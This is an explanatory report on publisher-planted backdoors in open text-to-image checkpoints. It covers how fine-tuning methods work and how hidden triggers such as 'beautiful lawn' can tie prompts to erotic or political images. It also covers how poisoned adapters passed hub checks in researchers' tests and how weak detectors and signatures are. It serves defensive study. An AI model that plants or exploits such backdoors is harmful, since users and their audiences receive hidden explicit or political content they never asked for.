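# Backdoors in open text-to-image models that users fine-tune, and the risk of hidden political or explicit content

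## How open text-to-image models work and how users fine-tune them

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish a checkpoint, the files that hold the model's trained weights, which are often billions of numbers that determine what it draws. Anyone can download a checkpoint from a model hub (a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai), run it on their own graphics card and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. Training a model from scratch costs far more than most people can afford, so users start from someone else's, as Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*.

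A user who fine-tunes someone else's model has to trust whoever trained it. The publisher, the person or firm that uploads the checkpoint, can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a prompt contains a particular trigger. Huang and colleagues describe a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model to make personal pictures and gets political or erotic images instead. This happens to a real user only if the backdoor works, the user types the trigger, her fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact, and nobody finds it first. How likely that is depends partly on what each part of the model does and which parts fine-tuning changes.

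A user might have five photos of her dog and want pictures of that particular dog on a beach or in the snow.

### From prompt to picture

Most published backdoor experiments ran on Stable Diffusion, a family of open models that follows the latent diffusion design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. This is slow on full-size pixels. Rombach and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 sample images that way would take about five days on one high-end processor. Their design speeds this up by removing the noise from a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents a compressed image. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, shrinks images into latents and restores them.

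Given a prompt such as "a photo of a dog on a beach", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed dictionary. It splits a string that isn't in the dictionary into smaller tokens, so "[V]" becomes an opening bracket, a V and a closing bracket. The text encoder then looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each token and runs the vectors through a neural network that adjusts each one for its context. The result is the embedding, a numerical version of the prompt.

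The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the time step (how much noise is still there) and the embedding, and predicts the noise. To form the image, the program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again, often dozens of times. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several scales.

Words steer the picture through layers called cross-attention. Each patch of the latent yields a query $Q$, each token in the embedding yields a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

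$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In plain terms, every patch compares itself with every token and takes in a mix, weighted towards the tokens that match it best. The keys and values come out of learned weight matrices, so this is one of the places where a word gets its visual meaning, and where somebody can give it a different one.

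Stable Diffusion also exaggerates the prompt. At each step it predicts the noise once with the embedding $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, then stretches the difference. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, write this as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\emptyset)\big)$$

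with a guidance scale $s$ of at least 1. A larger $s$ strengthens whatever the denoiser associates with the words, and that includes an association a publisher planted. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into a full-size image in a single pass.

### What the training rewards

Training uses pairs of pictures and captions. The program adds a known amount of noise to a picture's latent, asks the denoiser to predict that noise, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error:

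$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of the training picture and $c$ is the embedding of its caption. The true noise $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $t$ is a randomly chosen time step. The noisy latent $z_t$ blends $z$ and $\epsilon$, with more noise at larger $t$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise and time steps.

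The weights that this loss updates depend on the set-up. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Zhai and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion as using a pre-trained text encoder and autoencoder and updating only $\theta$.

The training loss does not check whether a caption matches its image. If photos of a backpack are captioned "[V] dog", the model reduces its loss by learning to draw backpacks when those words appear. Fine-tuning and many backdoors both rely on this, but they differ in who chooses the image-caption pairs and why.

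### Three ways to teach the model one dog

Fine-tuning that adds a single subject or style from a few images is called personalization. The word or words that stand for the new subject are called its identifier, here "[V] dog".

In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced textual inversion, which adds one word to the model's vocabulary. For the dog, "[V]" becomes a new token whose vector starts as a copy of the one for "dog". Training then minimises the loss above over the five photos, with captions such as "a photo of [V]", and changes only the new vector. Huang and colleagues describe the method as training the text encoder, which is imprecise because the encoder's lookup table gains one entry but its network keeps its old weights. Gal and colleagues worked on an earlier latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion weights, not on Stable Diffusion.

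A single vector can only represent things the frozen model can already draw. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the model itself. The user captions all five photos "a [V] dog" and runs ordinary training on them. The identifier, [V], should be a rare token, because the model would first have to unlearn the existing meaning of a common word like "special". The class word, here "dog", matters even more. Ruiz and colleagues measured likeness with DINO, an image network that is good at telling individual objects apart, and got 0.744 with the right class word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they labelled a backpack as a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical. An attacker who ties a familiar word to an unrelated picture also has to work against the word's existing meaning.

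Training on five photos has a side effect. The model starts to forget other dogs, and every "dog" drifts towards this one. DreamBooth counters the drift with a prior-preservation term. Before training, the user has the untouched model draw a stock of pictures for the plain prompt "a dog", up to about 1,000, and then trains on both sets at once. In the notation of Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PersGuard*, the loss becomes

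$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{pr})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The left half covers the user's photos. In the right half, $z'$ comes from the dog pictures the model generated itself, $c_{pr}$ is the embedding of "a dog", $\epsilon'$ and $t'$ are a fresh noise sample and time step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rehearsal term. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on 15 subjects with Imagen, a Google model. Adding the rehearsal term reduced the similarity between random members of the class and the taught subject from 0.664 to 0.493, but it also made the likeness slightly poorer (0.684 against 0.712). If the user's checkpoint is untrusted, the rehearsal pictures are too, because they come from that same checkpoint, and the term pulls the model back towards whatever its publisher made it draw for "a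 dog".

Descriptions of DreamBooth disagree about which weights it trains. Ruiz and colleagues got their best likeness by tuning all layers. *DreamTuner* (2023) takes this to include the text encoder, while Huang and colleagues say that such methods usually train only the denoiser and leave the text encoder frozen. People use both versions under the same name, and the difference matters a lot for backdoors because any weights the user doesn't train stay exactly as the publisher left them.

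LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores the changes made by fine-tuning in less space. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *LoRA*. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add a correction, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, so they hold far fewer numbers than $W_0$. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with a rank of 4 hold 8,000 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. For the language model GPT-3, this cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Liu and colleagues note that LoRA in image models usually modifies the cross-attention layers. The dog owner can train on the same five captioned photos as in DreamBooth and get a small adapter file, which she can keep separate, share,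 or merge permanently into the checkpoint.

| Method | Weights that move | Weights that stay fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One new token vector | Text encoder network, denoiser, autoencoder | A very small file |
| DreamBooth, denoiser only | The denoiser | Text encoder, autoencoder | A full new checkpoint |
| DreamBooth with text encoder | Denoiser and text encoder | Autoencoder | A full new checkpoint |
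| LoRA | The added matrices $A$ and $B$ | All original weights | A small adapter, separate or merged |

### A backdoor in the dog model

Suppose the publisher had trained the checkpoint to link "[V] dog" with portraits of a politician before releasing it. When the user types "a photo of a [V] dog on a beach", the politician appears. The words "[V] dog" are the trigger, and the portrait is the target content. The prompt "a dog on a beach" still produces a dog, so testing the model on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal the backdoor. Fine-tuning on her five photos trains the model to link "[V] dog" with those photos instead. The backdoor's persistence is how much of it remains after this training.

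A trigger can be an unusual character, an everyday phrase or a meaning, and it need not be the user's identifier. The target content also varies. Zhai and colleagues planted backdoors that add a small patch to the image, swap one object for another (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog) or change the style. Huang and colleagues targeted one specific object, because a picture of a particular president can do more harm than a picture of an unspecified person. They used personalization methods to plant the backdoor.

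### How researchers score a backdoor

The main metric is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the target content. Researchers usually use a classifier to check whether an image shows the target. Huang and colleagues generated 100 images per trigger and classified them with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If the trigger was "[V] car" and the target was a particular dog, they used CLIP to test whether each image was closer to "car" or to "dog". If 77 of the 100 images were closer to "dog", the rate would be 0.77.

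That test cannot tell the particular dog from any other dog, even though the attack was meant to be specific. It also forces a choice between two options, so a smeared image that shows neither is still counted as one of them. With 100 images, the difference between 0.99 and 1.00 is one image. The rate counts only prompts that already contain the trigger, so a backdoor can score 100% in the laboratory even if no user ever activates it.

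The other measures mostly serve to show that a backdoored model still behaves on normal prompts. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features, and the formula, here as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) gives it, compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together) of the reference set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

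$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, but *CADMA* (2026) points out that the score combines image quality and variety, so a change in it does not show which of the two changed. *TRIG* (2026) cites studies in which resizing and compression alone shifted the score, and in which the estimate's bias depended on the model being tested. The score also depends heavily on sample size. *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) follows the standard practice of generating 50,000 images, while Huang and colleagues generated 100 per concept. They also took their reference images from the clean model instead of using real photographs, which is unusual. When they compared the clean model with itself, using different starning noise, the FID ranged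 from about 6 for clocks to about 18 for cars. Only a gap well beyond that range is meaningful, and none of these values can be compared with an FID from another paper.

CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, or how closely they point in the same direction. Small differences in score can correspond to differences that people easily see. On Stable Diffusion, Ruiz and colleagues measured 0.305 for DreamBooth and 0.255 for textual inversion, and participants in their user study preferred DreamBooth for prompt fit by 81% to 12%. A version of the score that compares images with other images can fail to distinguish similar subjects. Ruiz and colleagues give the example of two different yellow clocks, which CLIP hardly separates because their descriptions are nearly identical. The same problem could give a high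 score to an image of a dog that isn't the user's.

Good FID and CLIP scores don't rule out a backdoor, because a model with a well-made backdoor would also score well on test prompts that don't contain the trigger.

### The open models of late 2026

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, but many newer models now compete with these versions. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 klein on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to NVIDIA. Krea 2 followed in June and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 in September (gen-ai.news, *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models in image generation*, 2026). FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion weights, came out in mid-October (gen-ai.news, *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). Users can also fine-tune Ideogram 4.0 on their own data, though commercial use requires a paid licence (The Decoder, *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight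 model with native 2K resolution*). Qwen-Image-2.1 runs even on older consumer graphics cards, so hobbyists can use it (Tom's Hardware, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*).

It is hard to say how many people fine-tune each of these models, but some do and share the results. *Chatr Labs Releases Its Most Capable Unrestricted Qwen-Image-2.1 Model*, a company announcement by Lin, describes an "uncensored" version trained on about a million images. Chatr Labs merged a LoRA-style adapter of rank 128 into Alibaba's model and put the result on Hugging Face. Anyone who fine-tunes that version has to trust both Alibaba and Chatr Labs.

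The newer models have the same chain of parts, but the parts are built differently. In the table, the information on FLUX.2 klein comes from NVIDIA, and the information on Krea 2 comes from Lee (2026), *Krea 2 Technical Report*.

| Part | Stable Diffusion in most experiments | FLUX.2 klein 4B | Krea 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP's text model | Qwen3, a language model of about 4 billion weights | Qwen3-VL, a language model that also handles images |
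| Denoiser | U-Net | Diffusion transformer of about 4 billion weights | Diffusion transformer |

A diffusion transformer replaces the U-Net with the kind of network that language models use. In FLUX.2 klein, the text encoder makes up about half of the weights, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* page lists it in a separate 8.05 GB folder. A user who trains only the denoiser therefore leaves about half of the model unchanged.

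Krea 2 also comes with a prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a short prompt into a more detailed one before the image model receives it. With an expander, the text encoder receives somewhat different words from the ones the user typed, so the expander could remove a trigger or, less probably, add one.

Some models also have a different training target. mlx-community's *FLUX.2 klein 4B bf16*, a version for Apple computers, describes a "rectified-flow" transformer, which learns the direction from noise towards the image, whereas Stable Diffusion learns the noise. The loss is still an average squared error that depends on the caption, so a mismatched image and caption should mislead these models in the same way, though experiments would have to show how easily and how often. Zhai and colleagues state that their method also applies to other text-to-image models, but they ran it on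 Stable Diffusion.

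## The publisher as attacker, and why reusing a checkpoint exposes its users

The dog owner knows the publisher of her checkpoint only as an account name on a hub. Huang and colleagues start from that situation in their threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Their attacker controls the entire training process and can upload the finished model to any open platform, but can't see the user's prompts and knows nothing specific about them. The attacker therefore has to choose a trigger before the upload by guessing which words a stranger will later type.

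Zhai and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions for two kinds of victim. A customer might pay a cloud service or an outside firm to train a model, which then plants a backdoor in it. Or somebody might release a backdoored model as a clean one, and a user fine-tunes it for a few steps on her own data. They call this second case the "pre-training and fine-tuning" scenario, and it describes the dog owner's situation. Unlike the training firm's customer, she has no contract and doesn't know whom to sue. But the publisher can't influence her five photos or her training run, so the backdoor has to survive her fine-tuning.

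Huang and colleagues also want the attack to take only tens of minutes on one graphics processor and to need only a few pictures of the target. Training a model from scratch, by comparison, can take hundreds or thousands of processor-days. If that goal is realistic, anyone who can fine-tune a model could carry out the attack, not just a company or a government.

In one hypothetical case, an artist fine-tunes a downloaded model to draw her pet as "[V] dog" and asks for "[V] dog standing on the beautiful lawn". The model's publisher has tied "beautiful lawn" to pictures of a naked person, so she gets an erotic picture, and if she shows her results in public, her audience sees it too. In another, a company fine-tunes a model on its shovels and gives it to people asked to come up with advertising ideas. The publisher has tied "miner" to pictures of Black miners, so every participant who writes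 about miners gets only those, and the publisher then reports the company for discrimination.

The shovel story is more interesting because it gives the attacker a motive and a way to profit from knowing the trigger. It also shows that much of the harm can come from the accusation, since a picture of a Black miner is harmless in itself. Both stories depart a little from the threat model's wording, in which the backdoor activates when the user types "a specific identifier". In both, the trigger is an ordinary phrase elsewhere in the prompt. This is a more plausible way to target a stranger, because a publisher can't know which identifier a user will pick.

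### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about a stranger's checkpoint has seven premises:

1. Users download other people's checkpoints because training their own costs too much.
2. Nobody can read a publisher's intent from the weights.
3. A planted backdoor leaves the model's ordinary output intact.
4. The backdoor survives the user's own fine-tuning.
5. Someone supplies the trigger.
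6. The resulting picture does harm.
7. The checks that hubs and users run miss the backdoor.

The dog owner's accident requires all of these premises to hold, so the argument is weaker than any single premise suggests. To use invented numbers, if a backdoor had an even chance of slipping past the checks, then of surviving her fine-tuning, and then of meeting its trigger, one user in eight would see the target content. Some versions of the threat need fewer premises. The fourth is unnecessary if the user runs the checkpoint as downloaded. The fifth is easily met if the attacker types the trigger. Zhai and colleagues mention that an innocent-looking prompt containing a trigger could get a pornographic picture past a filter that reads prompts. That attacker needs access to somebody's running copy of the model, such as one on a public website.

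The list also leaves out something that no laboratory experiment can supply, namely that a real publisher has bothered to do this.

The first two premises concern how people share models in general, while the others depend on the particular backdoor, the trigger and the user's training.

### Four problems that are easy to confuse with this one

An attacker can also put unwanted associations into a model by poisoning web data, which means posting doctored pictures or captions online and hoping that a developer collects them for training. In that case the publisher is a victim too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, consider it impractical for an attacker to manipulate massive public datasets. A malicious publisher doesn't face this obstacle, because they choose every picture and caption themselves and can also change the training loss or edit the weights directly.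 Cleaning the training data helps an honest publisher but doesn't protect users from a dishonest one.

Malware inside a model file attacks the user's computer. Older checkpoints often use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file, regardless of the prompt. That code might steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers that the model multiplies in the usual way, so it runs no commands and affects only the picture.

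Other models openly produce explicit images. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 checkpoints and adapters from eight hubs, all advertised for something that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. About three quarters offered sexual or nude content. The most downloaded, with some 19 million downloads, has "NSFW" in its name, so users can tell what it produces before they download it. They found these models by searching for 99 keywords and then classifying the descriptions, tags and sample images. This method can find advertised content, but it would miss a backdoor in a model advertised for pet portraits.

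Their study also shows that the mechanism behind a backdoor is common. Hubs use "trigger word" for what this report calls an identifier, the word that activates an adapter's advertised subject or style, and 77% of the models they collected disclose at least one. Many of these words have little to do with the content they activate. A backdoor trigger is technically the same kind of word, except that the publisher doesn't list it on the model's page.

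The openly explicit models hardly need their disclosed words to produce harmful images. Wang and colleagues had a vision-language model rate images from a sample of 170 of these models for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. On prompts for the content that each model specialises in, the average was 3.42 without the words and 3.49 with them, against 3.07 for their general-purpose base models. A backdoored model would have to show a large increase when its trigger word is added, because otherwise the user would soon notice the problem.

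Harmful pictures can also return after harmless fine-tuning of a model whose developer had trained them out, with no attacker involved.

### How much users depend on other people's checkpoints

Huang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues don't give the cost of training a text-to-image model from scratch, but the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (its documentation page) lists 150,000 hours on A100 processors, or about 17 years on a single one. Costs have since fallen, and PixArt-α, a 2023 model, reportedly needed roughly a tenth of that time. A company with a budget could now train a modest model of its own, so cost is a weaker reason to reuse a checkpoint than it was in 2023. This makes little difference to the dog owner, who would still need millions of captioned pictures and can download a better model for free.

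Download figures support the premise more directly. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports over 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.1 million for FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs. One automated system can fetch the same file many times a day, so these figures don't measure how many people download the models. They also don't show how many downloaders fine-tune them.

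Family trees come closer to that. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares the architecture or code. This definition suits backdoors well, because a backdoor in the weights passes to models that inherit them, but not to a model trained from scratch on the same design.

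Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped parent-child relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. FLUX.1-dev had more direct descendants than any other model on the site, including language models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, so someone who picks a model from the last generation relies on up to four other uploaders besides the one who published it. The map relies on uploaders to tag each model with its parent, and an uploader with something to hide can omit the tag or name the wrong parent.

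Almost everything published on Civitai depends on a separate checkpoint. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there between November 2022 and January 2025. Of these, 94.04% were adapters, which can't generate images without a compatible checkpoint, and only 4.28%, or about 9,900, were checkpoints.

The checkpoints in turn derive from a few base models. Of the models that Wang and colleagues collected, 22,135 name their base, and 79% of these belong to three families: Illustrious, Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, and Pony. Illustrious and Pony are community versions of SDXL, a larger member of the Stable Diffusion family. The sample contains only models advertised for restricted content, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A backdoor in one of these base models would reach a very large number of people, but thousands use and modify the models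 every day, and many might find it by chance. An attacker who isn't well known is more likely to publish a derivative model, which has fewer users and gets less scrutiny.

#### Copies, merges and borrowed names

A user may also download a familiar model from someone who didn't make it. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 41% of the entries were listings that one hub had copied from another. The largest copier, CivArchive, publishes no content rules and links to files stored elsewhere. The researchers traced 3,820 of those files to 942 repositories on Hugging Face, which belonged to 424 accounts. Four in five of these repositories had no model card or an empty one. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files.

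Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one of the most popular image models in the world. The company Runway removed the model's official page from Hugging Face in August 2024, and many people now get the model from a copy that the community maintains. There is no sign of anything wrong with the copy, but the people who maintain it didn't train the model.

An exact copy preserves any backdoor in the original. The effect of a merge is harder to predict, since it combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Each parent's backdoor could carry over at reduced strength. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of derivation. Wang and colleagues could identify only the merges that uploaders disclosed. They found 211 in their collection, including 63 whose uploaders reported building an adapter into a checkpoint.

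An attacker can also publish under a lookalike name. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. This was a demonstration, but the trick would work equally well for a text-to-image checkpoint. Unknown uploaders can get downloads even without imitating a name. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, benign-looking variants of popular adapters got more than 100 downloads within 24 hours.

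A careful user who reads the documentation will find less of it the further a model is from the original it derives from. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Short cards mostly come from hobbyists in a hurry, but because they are common, a malicious publisher who explains nothing does not stand out.

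Users do build on strangers' weights, though the cost of training their own is no longer the only reason. How exposed they are varies a lot. Someone who fine-tunes an official release from Black Forest Labs has to trust a company with a reputation to lose, but a user who starts from an anonymous merge of six other merges may not even know whom they are trusting.

### Whether anyone can read a publisher's intent from the weights

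The dog owner's honest adapter and a malicious one can both consist of two thin matrices for each layer, filled with small positive and negative numbers. The file has no label showing whether the matrices shift "[V] dog" towards her pet or towards a politician, and nobody has a method for turning them into a list of words and the pictures they produce.

Intent is even harder to determine, because honest publishers also have uses for backdoors. Huang and colleagues describe a company that trains its model to produce the company's logo when given the trigger "[X]". If a competitor later passes the model off as its own, the company can type the trigger to make the logo appear. The company plants this backdoor in almost the same way an attacker would. A user who discovered a hidden association in a model would therefore still need to know what it draws before she could call it malicious.

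Some backdoors leave a visible trace. If the publisher adds a new token to the dictionary, as textual inversion does, anyone can find the entry. Huang and colleagues think this helps little, since the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the user doesn't know which ones are new. That seems too pessimistic for models built on a known base. The original dictionary of CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x, is public, and a short program can compare it with the published model's dictionary in seconds. A new entry doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because honest publishers add them too, but it gives the user a short list of words to try. The comparison can't detect a backdoor that uses only old tokens.

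The same idea works for the rest of the checkpoint. If a publisher describes a model as Stable Diffusion 1.5 with some extra training of the denoiser, the user can subtract the original weights to see which parts changed. A changed text encoder would contradict that description. Changes in the denoiser would be expected, and the user couldn't tell from the subtraction how they affect the images.

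Software can also detect statistical traces of poisoning in weights that a person would miss. Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector that classifies an adapter as clean or poisoned from its weights. They trained it on 200 clean adapters and 200 that they had poisoned with their own method, then tested it on 100 more, half of them clean. Its best accuracy was 84% when the poisoned adapters had the same target content as in training, and 78% when the targets were unfamiliar. Accuracy depended heavily on which weight matrices the detector used. With only the query matrices of the attention layers, it was 50%, no better than chance.

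In its best runs, the detector was 84% accurate on 100 adapters. It caught all 50 poisoned ones but wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones, about a third. If one adapter in a thousand on a hub were poisoned, a moderator would have to deal with some 320 false alarms for every real find. Chen and colleagues quote a case study by Runpod, a cloud company, according to which Civitai users train 868,069 adapters a month. If users uploaded all of them and they resembled the ones in the test, the detector would wrongly flag about 278,000 every month.

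The second premise is therefore slightly too strong if taken literally, because a detector can learn to tell some poisoned weights from clean ones. The evidence comes from small adapters, one family of attacks and a test set that was half poisoned. The premise still holds in practice for a user who has a single downloaded checkpoint and no collection of known bad examples.

### What hubs, file formats and signatures can establish

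Chen and colleagues also tested their poisoned adapters on two real hubs, Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib. They report that both hubs moderate the preview images that come with an upload and compare file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) to catch people who repost someone else's work, but neither inspects the weights. The researchers uploaded adapters for versions of Stable Diffusion with a hidden brand logo or phishing address. All of them passed the hubs' checks and still produced the logo or address when run on the hubs' own image generators.

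The test was limited because Chen and colleagues kept the uploads private and deleted them right after the experiment. No other user could complain, and the hubs had little time to check the uploads again. The researchers say they make no claim about delayed scans or user reports. They also left out the explicit adapters, because uploading those would have broken the hubs' rules. They informed both hubs twice, and both acknowledged the findings without giving detailed plans for a fix.

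Checks that look at a model's page can also flag a harmless model because of its description and miss a political backdoor in a checkpoint with an inoffensive one. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose developers had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the model card. The phrases are unrelated to what the models draw. They are meant to deter theft, because a thief who copies the whole page to a strictly moderated site may trigger its censorship system.

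Other checks concern the file and where it came from.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | The scanner found no dangerous code that it recognises | What the weights draw |
| Safetensors format | Opening the weight file runs no hidden code | Whether the numbers contain a backdoor |
| Matching hash | The copy is identical to one particular file | Whether that file was clean |
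| Valid signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest |
| Provenance record | Which base, data and code somebody recorded | Whether the record is true and complete |

Safetensors is a file format that Hugging Face developed as a safer replacement for pickle. A short header gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no place for instructions that the computer would run on opening the file. This removes one serious danger, so every user should prefer it to pickle. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is stored as ordinary numbers. The name may mislead people, since "safe" refers to opening the file and not to the pictures the model generates.

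Signing a model works like signing other software. The publisher hashes the files and signs the hash with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one weight since the signing. This protects users from tampering by a third party, and it would expose a lookalike account if the user knows whose signature to expect. It doesn't protect them when the publisher is the attacker, because the signature on the poisoned file is valid. That signature could still help afterwards, because it ties the file to a key and makes it harder for the publisher to claim that somebody else changed it.

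A provenance record describes how a model was made. The parent tags on Hugging Face are a simple form, filled in by the uploader. In a stronger form, an independent training service would certify that it produced the weights from a specific base model, code and set of pictures. If the pictures and captions were also public, somebody could look for portraits of politicians captioned "[V] dog". Such a record would be real evidence about a backdoor, but publishers usually disclose much less, and hobbyists who train on pictures they have no rights to won't want to publish them.

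None of these checks involves generating an image. Someone has to run a checkpoint to learn what it does with a prompt, and such tests have their own difficulties.

### What has happened on real hubs

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code, including one that gave an outsider a remote connection to the machine that loaded it. These were malware attacks that targeted the computer.

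Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved unauthorised access to internal datasets and several internal clusters. It mentions no change to the model weights the site hosts.

Nobody appears to have documented a text-to-image backdoor that a real attacker planted in a model on a public hub. The known examples come from researchers.

The lack of reports is some evidence against crude backdoors in popular models, but very little evidence against rare triggers or backdoors in models with few users. The checks on Civitai and Liblib that Chen and colleagues describe don't look for backdoors. Wang and colleagues examined tens of thousands of suspicious models, but chose them by how they were advertised. A user who gets one bizarre picture will probably blame the model's quality and generate another. A rare trigger could therefore go unnoticed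 for years. But if a popular checkpoint produced nudity whenever a prompt contained a common phrase such as "beautiful lawn", its users would see the images and post them within days.

### Who answers for a poisoned model

Suppose the dog owner merges her adapter into the checkpoint and opens a website that sells pet portraits. A customer asks for a dog on a beautiful lawn and gets pornography. The publisher, the dog owner and the hub all contributed to this. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the analysis below is an estimate based on existing rules.

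The publisher is the most obvious person to blame. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of a program or data. A prosecutor would have to argue that a wrong picture counts as damage even though the user installed the model herself. Fraud might be an easier charge if the publisher described the model as clean and stood to gain. Either way, someone would first have to identify the person behind the account and show, with evidence beyond the weights, that the association was deliberate.

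The dog owner is easier to find than the publisher. The licence of the first Stable Diffusion models supplies them "as is" and makes users accountable for the output they generate. These terms may not protect a publisher who deliberately sabotaged the model, but they leave an innocent user to prove the sabotage. The terms may also have changed before the model reached her. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs of models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them. The child's licence was usually looser, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. A restriction on sexual content in the original model's licence may therefore be missing from the licence of the version she downloads.

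In the European Union, fine-tuning on five photos wouldn't make her responsible for the whole model under the AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used in the original training, and she would use far less. Product liability is a greater concern for her business. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a paid product can be liable for its defects. So the directive might not apply to a hobbyist publisher but would still apply to the pet-portrait business. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It would not normally cover a customer's shock or a ruined reputation.

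Hubs mostly set their own rules. Under EU law, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload as long as it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Whether a backdoored model breaks a hub's rules depends on the target content. Wang and colleagues compared the published rules of seven hubs and found that all seven prohibit or restrict fake likenesses of real people, which would cover many political targets. Five restrict political misinformation, four restrict the most explicit sexual material, and four restrict spam and deception. On their reading, Hugging Face restricts only fake likenesses among these four categories. A hidden trigger for ordinary nudity could therefore break one hub's rules and be allowed on another, even though the problem is that the trigger is hidden.

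If the dog owner has uploaded her own fine-tuned version, the hub will see her account as its source and may well remove that version along with the original. Removal also leaves copies in circulation. About 12% of the models Wang and colleagues collected were still available through CivArchive after their original hubs had banned them, and a hub can't recall copies that users have already downloaded and fine-tuned.

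## Implanting a backdoor by retraining or editing the model

A publisher who wants "[V] dog" to produce a portrait of a politician also has to leave every other prompt working as before, because few people keep a checkpoint that draws bad pictures. The attacks in this section combine both goals in a single training loss or calculation. They differ in which parts of the model they change, which affects both the resources they need and what they can make the model draw.

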